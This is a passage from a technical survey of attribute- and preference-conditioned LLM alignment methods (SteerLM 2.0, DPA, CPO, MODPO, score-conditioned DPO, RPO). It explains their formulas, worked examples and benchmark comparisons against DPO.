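In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and proposed SteerLM 2.0 to address it. They use the same formula from Bayes' rule, with $a$ in place of $v$ for the requested attributes, but build the ideal distribution explicitly and train the policy to match it. An ordinary SFT model supplies $P(y \mid x)$, and the reward model supplies $P(a \mid x, y)$. The reward model predicts one number per attribute, so they convert each number into probabilities for the five rating levels. They divide the prediction by 4 to get a value $r$ between 0 and 1, then use a beta distribution with parameters $24r$ and $24(1-r)$. The probability of each level is the area under this distribution within that level's interval. For example, a predicted helpfulness of 3 gives a distribution centred on 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.35 rating points.

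Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | SFT probability | Probability of the requested scores | Product | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

The third response was the least likely under the SFT model, but it fits the request best and ends up with more than half of the probability.

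The training objective is to minimise the KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the policy $Q_\theta(y \mid a, x)$. Sampling from the ideal distribution is impractical, so the original SteerLM model $Q'$ writes ten responses to each prompt, and weights correct for the difference between the two distributions:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a \mid y_i, x)\, P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}, \qquad b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

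Dividing each set of weights by its sum gives $w'_i$, the target share of response $i$ within the group, and $b'_i$, its share under the current policy. The push on the response's log-probability is $w'_i - b'_i$. At the start, the policy equals $Q'$, so $b'_i$ is 0.1 for each of the ten responses. A response with a target share of 0.3 then gets an upward push of 0.2, and one with a target share of 0.02 gets a downward push of 0.08.

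SteerLM 2.0 compares responses to the same prompt and lowers the probability of those that fit the request badly, which the original SteerLM never does directly. RPO's loss for several responses also adjusts each response's probability according to the difference between its target share and its share under the policy. This helps explain why Sun and colleagues could treat SteerLM 2.0 as a special case of RPO.

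### SteerLM 2.0 against DPO and PPO

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 70B. Every method used the HelpSteer2 ratings, either directly or through a reward model trained on them, but the training prompts differed. PPO used HelpSteer2's prompts, while iterative DPO and SteerLM 2.0 each used 20,000 prompts from the team's SFT dataset, Daring Anteater. Both sampled ten responses per prompt, but iterative DPO kept only the best and worst as a pair, while SteerLM 2.0 used all ten.

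| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO on HelpSteer2 | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, then iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, round 1 | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, round 2 | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

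SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT-Bench, whose prompts often contain several requirements. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing ten similar responses helps the model detect small mistakes. But they also used MT-Bench to choose checkpoints, and SteerLM 2.0 scored below the SFT model on the other three benchmarks. Some of those differences are within the margin of error, but the results don't show a general improvement. DPO did better on TruthfulQA and Arena-Hard.

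The experiment also didn't test how closely responses match requested scores, which is what SteerLM 2.0 was designed to improve. Training used only one set of requested scores, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2, and the benchmarks measure general quality.

Conditioning on scores helps less when nearly all the training examples are good, because the scores help the model separate good examples from bad ones. On Open Assistant, where quality varies widely, the original SteerLM raised the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 and the Arena-Hard score from 9.8 to 19.2. On Daring Anteater, where a strong model wrote most of the responses, it raised MT-Bench only from 7.96 to 8.17 and left Arena-Hard almost unchanged.

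### A version that drifted

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result for SteerLM. Its method, ALT, conditions on phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful" instead of numbers. The paper compares ALT with an adaptation of SteerLM on a dialogue task, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-3.5 assigned each response to one of four categories. ALT used the category's name as the label, while the SteerLM version used a string such as `harmful:0,helpful:2`.

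Over 20 rounds, ALT increased the number of responses in the best category by 49% and halved the number of harmful ones. The SteerLM version became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for instance by refusing to answer or changing the subject. It also drifted far from the SFT model, and its responses had very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned them very low probability. When asked what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, it generated repeated claims that the sister was not a living person.

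The version used by Abadal Lloret and colleagues differed considerably from the original SteerLM. It had no trained attribute predictor and only two attributes, with two or three levels each. The original trains once on a large existing dataset, with at most one round on its own responses, whereas they sampled from the current model and retrained it in every round, so errors can accumulate. They removed the KL penalty, but the original has none either, and ALT stayed close to the SFT model without it.

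The two methods' labels differed only in wording, so the most likely explanation is that a small model learns more easily from phrases than from strings of digits. Two other experiments in the paper support this explanation. They used Quark, an earlier method that conditions on special tokens representing five levels of reward. Replacing the tokens with phrases lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.148 to 0.082 in one experiment and raised the win rate of summaries against PPO's from 36% to 50% in the other. The drift is therefore more a reason for caution about numeric labels and repeated self-training in small models than about the original one-pass recipe.

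### Score conditioning inside DPO

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, combined score conditioning with preference pairs. Their method leaves the DPO loss unchanged and rewrites the data. Each pair appears twice, with an instruction such as "generate responses of score 9" added to the prompt. The goal-conditioned reward for a requested score $g$ is

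$$R(x,y,g) = -\big(g - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

so the better response is the one whose score is closer to the request. In pair A, the response rated 9 wins when the prompt requests a 9, and the response rated 8 wins when it requests an 8. Pair B produces one example for a request of 9 and another for a request of 2. After training, the developer requests the highest possible score, 10.

This method uses the level of each score but not the margin between scores. When the requested score is 9, the losing response has a goal-conditioned reward of −1 in pair A and −49 in pair B, but DPO uses only which response wins. The loss for each request still approaches its minimum only as Δ goes to infinity.

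If the model ignored the requested score, the two copies of a pair would push Δ in opposite directions, and their combined loss would be lowest at Δ = 0. Training can therefore move Δ away from 0 only by making it depend on the requested score, which should limit how much training lowers the probability of good responses that narrowly lost. On held-out UltraFeedback data, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO sharply lowered the log-probability of rejected responses with scores of 5 or more, while their method lowered it only slightly.

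They also claim that the method stops a model from learning poor responses that win their comparisons. In their example, three responses have scores of 9, 1 and 0, and the data contains two pairs, in which the responses rated 9 and 1 each beat the one rated 0. Training with DPO on these pairs doesn't teach the model to prefer the response rated 9 to the one rated 1. A policy that maximises the goal-conditioned reward would always choose the response rated 9 when conditioned on a score of 9. But the rewritten data for that score compares this response only with the one rated 0, so the loss doesn't rule out the response rated 1, and the network has to generalise from other prompts to avoid it.

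The main tests used UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on Arena-Hard.

| Training | Qwen2 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2 7B, Arena-Hard | Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | Gemma 2 9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 24.3 | 49.2 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 21.5 | 21.9 | 50.7 | 35.8 |
| DPO on rewritten data | 31.2 | 30.1 | 59.3 | 43.9 |
| DPO on rewritten data, half the prompts | 29.6 | 26.9 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
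| DPO on data rewritten with implicit rewards | 32.6 | 28.3 | not tested | not tested |

The gains over DPO are large by the standards of this field. The version with half the prompts has as many pairs as ordinary DPO and still did better, so having twice as many pairs doesn't fully explain the gains. The instruction accounts for part of the difference, since adding "score 10" to the ordinary DPO model's prompts raised Qwen's win rate from 21.5% to 24.4%. The model trained on rewritten data does respond to the number, reaching 31.2% when asked for 10, 28.7% for 8 and 25.6% for 6.

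In the last row, the scores came from the implicit rewards of a model already trained with DPO on binary labels, so training used no ratings of individual responses. The AlpacaEval result was slightly better than with GPT-4's scores, and the Arena-Hard result slightly worse. Most of the improvement on Qwen therefore seems to come from conditioning itself rather than from graded information that binary labels lack.

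Zhang and colleagues also conditioned on several scores at once, as SteerLM does. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own responses, using scores for five attributes from the ArmoRM reward model. The trained model's length-controlled win rate was 56.6%, compared with 53.7% for SimPO using rankings from the same reward model. In a separate comparison on UltraFeedback, the reward-augmented model had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than SteerLM.

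### SteerLM in 2025 and 2026

The conference version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues still used SteerLM as a research baseline in 2025. It is unclear whether NVIDIA still uses SteerLM for its models. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B with DPO and RPO in 2024, and its later HelpSteer work focused on reward models and reinforcement learning. SteerLM's attribute predictor influenced that work more than its conditioned policy did, since the predictor developed into the regression reward models trained on HelpSteer2.

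*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moves conditioning from fine-tuning to pretraining. Its 3-billion-parameter model learns to follow 844 features that describe the upcoming text, rather than a few human ratings. The features are derived from another language model's internal activations. A separate encoder processes them, and the text cannot alter its output. In SteerLM, by contrast, the scores are in the same text stream as the user's prompt, so the prompt can weaken their influence on the response.

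## Conditioning on a preference direction: DPA

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer) introduced Directional Preference Alignment (DPA). A DPA request specifies how much each quality matters relative to the others, rather than a target for every score as in SteerLM. These weights are a list of numbers, such as (0.8, −0.6) for answers that are helpful but short, and they go into the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before a conversation.

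### One reward for users who disagree

A single reward ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order for everyone. Suppose two of three users prefer a detailed answer and the third prefers a short one. A reward model trained on their choices scores the detailed answer higher, so a policy that maximises the reward gives all three users the detailed answer. A graded margin doesn't help, since averaging the users' margins still produces one number.

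Wang and colleagues call this the Condorcet paradox, though the term usually refers to a worse problem, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no ranking matches all three majorities. The simpler case is enough to motivate their method, because a single reward cannot satisfy the third user without disappointing the other two.

### Reward vectors and directions

DPA keeps the scores for different attributes separate. With $k$ attributes, each response has a reward vector

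$$r(x,y) = \big(r_1(x,y), \ldots, r_k(x,y)\big)$$

A user's preference is a vector $v$ of the same size, whose squared entries add up to 1. The reward for that user is the weighted sum

$$R(x,v,y) = v \cdot r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

Turning several objectives into one number in this way is called linear scalarisation. The table shows it applied to two responses scored out of 100.

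| Response | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Reward under $v = (1, 0)$ | Reward under $v = (0.8, -0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90 | 80 | 90 | 24 |
| Short | 70 | 30 | 70 | 38 |

A user who cares only about helpfulness gets the long response, while one who also wants concision gets the short one, even though the responses' scores are unchanged. The choice flips when $v$ has turned about 22° from pure helpfulness towards concision, where the long response's 20-point lead in helpfulness exactly offsets its 50 extra points of verbosity. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is past that point, at 37°.

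Doubling every weight doubles every reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. Only the direction of $v$ affects the ranking, so DPA can fix its length at 1. This means the squares of the weights sum to 1, not the weights themselves. Under (0.8, −0.6), three extra points of helpfulness offset four extra points of verbosity.

The trade-off between attributes also depends on the scales of their scores. If the reward model rated verbosity out of 10, the two responses would score 67.2 and 54.2 under the same $v$, and the long one would again score higher. Wang and colleagues rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 100, but a direction still has meaning only with respect to a particular reward model.

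### Fine-tuning on the winners

DPA's policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)$ takes the direction as an input along with the prompt. The aim is to maximise the average of $v \cdot r(x,y)$ over prompts and over the directions that the developer expects users to want. Training has five steps:

1. Train a reward model by regression on rated responses, minimising the squared error between its predicted vector and the actual ratings.
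2. Draw a prompt $x$ and a direction $v$, and have the current policy write $n$ responses.
3. Score each response with $v \cdot r$ and keep only the best one, $y^*$.
4. Fine-tune a model on these winners, with $v$ in the system prompt.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model as the policy.

The loss in step 4 is the ordinary supervised loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, v)$. It doesn't include the $n-1$ losing responses, and it has no Δ, margin or reference policy. A winner with a reward of 38 produces the same training example whether the runner-up had 37 or 5. Graded scores affect training only by deciding which response wins under each direction.

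If helpfulness is the only objective and $n = 2$, DPA keeps the response rated 9 in both pair A and pair B. It drops the responses rated 8 and 2, so no term in the loss specifically lowers the probability of the response rated 8. But DPA also discards the absolute level of the scores, which SteerLM keeps, so it trains the model to write the best sampled response even if that response deserves only a 2.

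The number of samples, $n$, determines how selective each round is. The best of 16 responses ranks, on average, at about the 94th percentile of the policy's responses, measured along $v$. With a larger $n$, the winners are better but less typical of the current policy, so raising $n$ has an effect similar to weakening the KL penalty.

### Requests that no response can meet

Wang and colleagues designed DPA partly to address a weakness of SteerLM. Suppose a user asks for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness score of 10 and a verbosity score of 1. There may be no such summary, because a few words cannot cover the plot. SteerLM then has no example to follow, so its output may be unpredictable.

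A direction avoids the problem because it weights the attributes instead of setting target scores for them. If a prompt allows only the long and short responses in the table, no response has a helpfulness of 90 and a verbosity of 30. But under any $v$, either one of the two has the higher reward or they tie, so every direction has a best attainable response.

This guarantee covers only the existence of a best response. The trained policy can still fail to find it for directions that were rare or absent in training, just as SteerLM can fail on unfamiliar scores. A direction also can't specify the level of an attribute. A user who needs an answer of moderate length can ask SteerLM for a verbosity of 2, but with DPA they can only adjust the trade-off between attributes and check the result. The same direction may give a paragraph on one prompt and a page on another.

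### The Mistral 7B experiments

Wang and colleagues tested DPA with two objectives, helpfulness and verbosity. They trained their reward model from Mistral 7B on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback together. Its helpfulness score is the average of four UltraFeedback attributes, and its verbosity score follows HelpSteer's human ratings.

The policy also started from an SFT version of Mistral 7B. The training directions were spread evenly from (1, 0), which rewards only helpfulness, to (0.71, −0.71), which gives equal weight to helpfulness and concision. The team left out directions that reward longer answers, because the helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together and a model that maximises helpfulness already writes at length.

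The SFT model had not been trained on directions, so it was a poor source of samples for the first round. The team instead trained a SteerLM model on half of the UltraFeedback prompts and used it to generate 80 responses to each prompt in the other half, with a variety of requested scores. In later rounds, the latest DPA model generated 16 responses for each of five directions. Each of the four rounds took about 60 GPU hours. Every round fine-tuned the original SFT checkpoint again, using the half of the prompts that the sampling model had not been trained on. About 15% of the fine-tuning data was original UltraFeedback responses, included to limit the loss of general ability.

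The DPO baseline was Zephyr-β, which started from the same SFT checkpoint and also used UltraFeedback. The team generated answers to 2,000 held-out prompts under ten directions and averaged the reward model's scores. On a plot of helpfulness against verbosity, DPO gave a single point, while DPA gave a curve. From the first round, DPA's curve Pareto-dominated the SFT, DPO and SteerLM models, which means it offered a better trade-off between the two scores. Each round improved on the previous one.

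The curve shows that one model's behaviour can change smoothly with the direction. The comparison with DPO is less convincing, because the reward model that scored the answers also selected DPA's training data, while DPO never used its scores. DPO also trained on a fixed set of responses, whereas DPA learned from 80 new ones per prompt in every round. A model trained on the best of 16 responses under $v = (1, 0)$ alone would have shown how much of the gain came from repeated sampling rather than from the directions.

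SteerLM's result depends on the scores requested. The team chose five verbosity levels and paired each with the highest helpfulness score found at that level in UltraFeedback. These combinations may be unattainable for many prompts. The test therefore fairly illustrates the attainability problem, but less demanding requests might have given SteerLM a better curve.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rate responses differently, so a policy that closely fits the reward model may not score well with GPT-4 Turbo. A judge's bias towards long answers could also lower the scores of DPA's more concise settings. On this evidence, DPA's answers are about as good as DPO's, and its advantage is control over their length.

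### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot reach

Suppose the same prompt also allows a medium response, with a helpfulness of 78 and a verbosity of 55. It is more concise than the long response and more helpful than the short one, so neither beats it on both scores, but it doesn't win under any direction.

| Response | Scores | $v = (1, 0)$ | $v = (0.93, -0.37)$ | $v = (0.8, -0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
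| Long | (90, 80) | 90 | 54.1 | 24 |
| Medium | (78, 55) | 78 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| Short | (70, 30) | 70 | 54.0 | 38 |

The long and short responses' scores average (80, 55), which beats the medium response's (78, 55) whenever helpfulness has a positive weight. The better of the two is at least as good as their average, so one of them always beats the medium response. With a helpfulness of 82 instead of 78, the medium response would win under the middle direction. *ParetoHqD* (2025) describes the general problem that, where the front of best trade-offs curves inwards, a weighted sum selects only the endpoints. It also notes that very different responses can get the same weighted score, as the long and short ones nearly do in the middle column, so training may mix them under one preference.

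Other ways of combining scores can select the medium response. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) discusses the Tchebyshev rule, which weights a response's shortfall from the ideal on each objective and favours the response whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Here the ideal is a helpfulness of 90 with a verbosity of 30. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on verbosity, the largest weighted shortfall is 20 for the long response, 12 for the short one and 10 for the medium one, so the medium one wins. However, nonlinear rules can be hard to optimise. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several in reinforcement learning and reports failures, including gradients too noisy for PPO to control.

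Another option is to set a limit on one objective and maximise the other. If a user wants the most helpful answer with a verbosity of at most 60, the medium response is the right one. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) trains policies this way, with minimum levels for the secondary objectives. But a limit can be impossible to satisfy, which is the problem DPA was meant to avoid.

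How much the gap matters depends on whether a policy is judged by its average scores or by single responses. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) says that fixed linear weights provably miss such parts of the front, and it adjusts the weights during training instead. But a policy that randomly gives the long response half of the time and the short one the other half has average scores of (80, 55), which is better than always giving the medium response. A sufficiently flexible policy therefore loses nothing on average by ignoring the medium response, though a user who reads only one answer and wants it to be of moderate length is worse off.

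### Controllable Preference Optimization

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, combine stated scores with a pairwise loss. In their method (CPO), a user can state a score from 1 to 5 for some objectives and leave the rest open. The first training stage is close to SteerLM's. The second stage ranks pairs of responses by

$$R = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if the user states a score } c_i \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

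Here $p_i$ is the response's actual score on objective $i$, $\omega_i$ is the objective's weight, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strictly to enforce the request. The model then trains with the DPO loss, using the higher-ranked response as the preferred one. Both the policy and the reference policy are conditioned on the requested scores.

Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and another scores 3 and 4. With $\omega_i = 0.5$ for both objectives, the first wins 4 to 3.5 if the user states nothing. If the user asks for a helpfulness of 3 and $\lambda = 1$, the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 2, so the preference reverses.

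This ranking also weakens DPA's objection to stated scores. If no response matches the request, CPO still trains the model to prefer the closest one. The attainability problem therefore comes from how SteerLM learns from scores, which is by training the model to imitate only responses that match, and not from stated scores in general.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with 114,000 examples in the first stage and 120,000 pairs in the second. GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten, using MT-Bench for helpfulness, a hallucination benchmark for honesty, and 200 jailbreak prompts for harmlessness. Curry-DPO, one of the baselines, trains on the different objectives in separate rounds.

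| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, first stage only | 6.43 | 8.50 | 5.18 | 6.70 |
| CPO, helpfulness set to 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, honesty set to 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, harmlessness set to 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| CPO, matching request for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

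The headline average of 7.69 comes from changing the request to suit each benchmark. No single setting in the table beats Curry-DPO's 6.71, and the baselines were given no information about which quality each test would measure. The results show that the requests work, and that the user or developer has to make the right one. They are weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that CPO removes the conflict between objectives, since helpfulness was three points lower with harmlessness set to 5 than with helpfulness set to 5.

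Giving users this control is also risky. With helpfulness and honesty set to 5, the model listed methods when asked how to hide money from the police. When harmlessness was also set to 5, it refused and suggested legal ways to manage wealth. Guo and colleagues advise developers to consider carefully whether to give users full access.

### Testing DPA's directions

Later papers seldom compare their methods with DPA directly. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, calls DPA the closest related method but could not run it because the full training code was not public. His method learns one change to the model's parameters for helpfulness and another for verbosity, then adds them in whatever proportions the user wants. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with DPA's reward model as the judge, he reports smoother trade-offs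 than with ordinary DPO models combined in the same way. However, the scores are not stable enough to rely on. The DPO model with only the helpfulness change scored 31.5 for helpfulness in one of three series of tests and about 51 in the other two, although his decoding method should always give the same answers.

In the most direct test, *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined whether the released DPA model responds best when given exactly the direction the user wants. The baseline sampled five responses under the stated direction, and the alternative sampled one response under each of five directions within 30° of it. DPA's reward model picked the best response from each set according to the stated direction, and GPT-4o-mini compared the two picks. The table gives the alternative's win rate at different angles from pure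 helpfulness.

| Angle of stated direction | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 55.1% | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| 25° | 58.1% | 59.1% | 59.5% |
| 45° | 69.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

A policy that had fully learned to maximise $v \cdot r$ should do at least as well under the stated direction as under its neighbours. The DPA model falls short of this, by more at wider angles, and 45° on either side of pure helpfulness is at or beyond the edge of its training range. Mao and colleagues conclude that training covers such directions poorly. That can't be the whole explanation, because a Mistral model with no training on directions gained even more from the same method on HelpSteer2, where the win rate rose from 52.1% at 10° to 94.3% at 45°. Using five different directions may also produce more varied responses to choose from.

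### Which objectives and weights to train on

A preference direction is useful only if the objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted how often two objectives favour different responses in the same HelpSteer pair. Helpfulness and correctness did so in 2.7% of pairs, helpfulness and coherence in 6.7%, and helpfulness and concision in 77.4%. DPA's weights on helpfulness and verbosity therefore give users a real choice, while a separate weight for correctness would seldom change which response wins.

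They trained models with Multi-Objective DPO (MODPO), which puts the weighting into a pairwise loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (1-w)\,m_2}{w}\right)$$

MODPO trains on preference pairs from the first objective, which has weight $w$, and uses $m_2$, the preferred response's lead on the second objective as scored by a reward model. The policy's implicit reward should equal the weighted sum of the two rewards, so the loss subtracts the second reward's weighted contribution and divides by $w$ to recover the first reward. The subtracted term is an offset like ODPO's, but it comes from the second objective and can be negative. With $w = 0.5$ and $m_2 = 2$, the preferred response's implicit reward has to lead by an extra 1. Unlike DPA, MODPO needs a separate model for each weighting.

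Tsoi and Dönmez's results also show that reward model scores can suggest a trade-off between two qualities that is mostly a side effect of how the model writes. On UltraFeedback, every trained model scored worse than its reference on the second objective, which looked like a conflict between the objectives. But many of the answers were long and repetitive, and blocking repetition during generation raised both objectives' scores by 0.10 to 0.15. Typical scores elsewhere in the study were 0.6 to 0.7.

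The choice of training weights also affects which trade-offs the model learns. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) puts weights in the prompt as percentages, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trains with reinforcement learning on the weighted reward. Drawing weights mostly from the middle of the range taught the model good trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness but not between humour and helpfulness. Drawing more weights from the extremes fixed the trade-offs for the second pair. DPA's uniform spread of angles might therefore work for some objectives but fail for others.

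Their method, MAESTRO, shifts the distribution of weights during training towards those with the lowest weighted reward. A weighting may have a low reward because it has had too little training or only because it is hard to satisfy, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two. Lee and colleagues report the best front on most of their tasks, with up to three objectives, after about nine GPU hours of training. Their table of existing methods omits DPA but includes Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt as SteerLM does. They object that such methods require the developer to know the range of each reward in advance, which is a milder form of the DPA paper's objection to SteerLM.

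All of these methods require someone to supply the weights. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) instead infers them from each prompt, so users don't have to choose them but lose the explicit control that DPA was designed to give.

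## Comparison with plain DPO

The table gives the closest available comparison with DPO for each method. MMPO has two rows because its lead over DPO depends heavily on the training data.

| Method | Base model | Training data | Baseline | Measure | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO | GPT-J 6B | Reddit summaries with human ratings | DPO, same pairs | Head-to-head wins, GPT-4 as judge | 53.6% of comparisons won (mean of five temperatures) |
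| Scaled DPO | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | HelpSteer2-Preference | DPO, same pairs | Arena-Hard | +0.1 points |
| MMPO | Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | DPO, same pairs | MT-bench (out of 10) | +0.13 |
| MMPO | Gemma 7B | SHP votes | DPO, same pairs | MT-bench (out of 10) | +0.74 |
| RPO, KL form | Llama 3 8B | Reward-model scores on real user prompts | DPO, same pairs | Win rate against the SFT model | +1.2 points |
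| QRPO | Llama 8B and Mistral 7B | Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback | DPO, same tuning budget | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | +3.9 points (mean of four settings) |
| SteerLM | Llama 2 70B | Open Assistant | DPO on Open Assistant | MT-bench (out of 10) | −0.08 |
| Score-conditioned DPO | Qwen2 7B | UltraFeedback | DPO on the original pairs | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | +9.7 points |
| DPA | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | Zephyr-β, a DPO model | AlpacaEval 2 | About level |

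The last column mixes several scales, so it can't be used to rank the methods. Score-conditioned DPO has the largest lead on AlpacaEval, but this is weak evidence for graded scores, because the method did about as well with scores derived from binary labels. SteerLM's difference becomes +0.56 if the model also gets the HelpSteer ratings, which the DPO baseline did not have.

### NVIDIA's controlled study

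Sun and colleagues designed their February 2025 study to isolate the effect of the training loss. In most comparisons, one judge labels the training data and a different one scores the benchmark, so a method can fit its labels better and still score worse. In this study, Nemotron-4 340B's reward model does both, so its scores are correct by definition and the results show how well each loss optimises a known judge.

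The team first fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 responses from a stronger model. For each of 120,000 further prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, they sampled several responses from the fine-tuned model. The judge scored all the responses, and the team used the highest-scoring one as the preferred response and a randomly chosen one as the rejected response. They ran each offline method for one pass over these pairs.

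The team used 1,024 validation prompts to choose settings and checkpoints. They then tested the models on another 1,024 LMSYS prompts and 805 prompts from AlpacaEval. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with 95% intervals for the 8B figures. Each 70B figure comes from a single run.

| Offline loss | 8B, LMSYS | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, LMSYS | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2% | 71.6 ± 2.0% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
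| SimPO | 71.6 ± 1.1% | 72.0 ± 1.6% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| KTO | 65.8 ± 3.0% | 62.8 ± 1.7% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| RPO, KL form | 69.1 ± 1.5% | 72.8 ± 0.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO, squared error | 63.3 ± 1.3% | 62.8 ± 0.2% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

DPO used only the judge's ranking of each pair, while RPO also used the difference between the two scores. The extra information had no clear effect. The KL form of RPO scored 1.2 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval at 8B and 1.3 points lower at 70B. DPO scored higher on the LMSYS prompts at both sizes.

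The 70B differences are hard to interpret. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of prompts alone, and training adds more variation. The team also ran offline RPO at 70B as the first of several rounds, and that run reached 79.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 80.9% in the table. This 1.6-point gap between two runs of the same method is larger than the gap between RPO and DPO.

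The squared-error form did much worse, scoring almost 9 points below DPO on AlpacaEval at both sizes. Both forms were trained with the same scores and have the same theoretical optimum, so the choice of distance mattered more than whether the loss used score differences. Sun and colleagues recommend the KL form for offline training on human labels, but their results give no reason to prefer it to DPO.

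### What the study implies for MMPO

MMPO and the KL form of RPO produce identical updates when their targets match, so the RPO results also test MMPO with margins from a reward model. The soft targets did not improve on DPO's label of 1, even though the test gave MMPO one advantage, margins that contain no error.

Other features of the study also leave soft targets little to correct. The judge never mislabels a pair, whereas Kim and colleagues found their largest gain on Reddit votes, where a lead of one or two votes may point to the wrong comment. The study pairs the best response with a random one, which produces wider margins than pairing responses at random, so near-ties are less common. It also trained for only one pass over the data, while DPO's overfitting appeared in the third pass in Kim and colleagues' runs.

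Another uncertainty is the value of $\eta$, which converts score differences into targets. The judge's scores cover a narrow range. DPO raised the 8B model's average score on AlpacaEval only from 5.38 to 5.60, but that was enough to win 71.6% of comparisons. If two responses differ by 0.5, the target probability is 0.62 with $\eta = 1$, 0.993 with $\eta = 10$ and practically 1 with $\eta = 100$. Sun and colleagues searched this whole range but don't report the value they chose. If the best value was high, their tuned RPO was almost the same as DPO, and similar results would be unsurprising. That would still count against soft targets in this setting, since tuning could have chosen softer targets with a lower $\eta$.

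The prompts are also all general chat requests, and the win rates don't control for length. Results might differ for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

### Using the scores online

A developer with a reward model can also use it to score new responses during training. The study compares both uses of the same reward model, and the table gives win rates on the AlpacaEval prompts. RLOO is the reinforcement learning method that matches the squared-error form of online RPO.

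| Training | Source of scores or labels | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | True judge, ranking only | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| Offline RPO, KL form | True judge | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| Online RPO, KL form | True judge | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| Online RLOO | True judge | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| Online RPO, KL form | Learnt reward model | 58.5% | 52.2% |
| Online RLOO | Learnt reward model | 56.7% | 53.8% |

With the true judge, online RPO beat offline DPO by 6.3 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. The 70B model achieved this in at most 250 updates, which covered 13% of the training prompts. Scores were therefore more useful for judging newly generated responses than for setting targets on existing ones. But online training does not always produce a better model, since RLOO at 70B finished 6 points below offline DPO.

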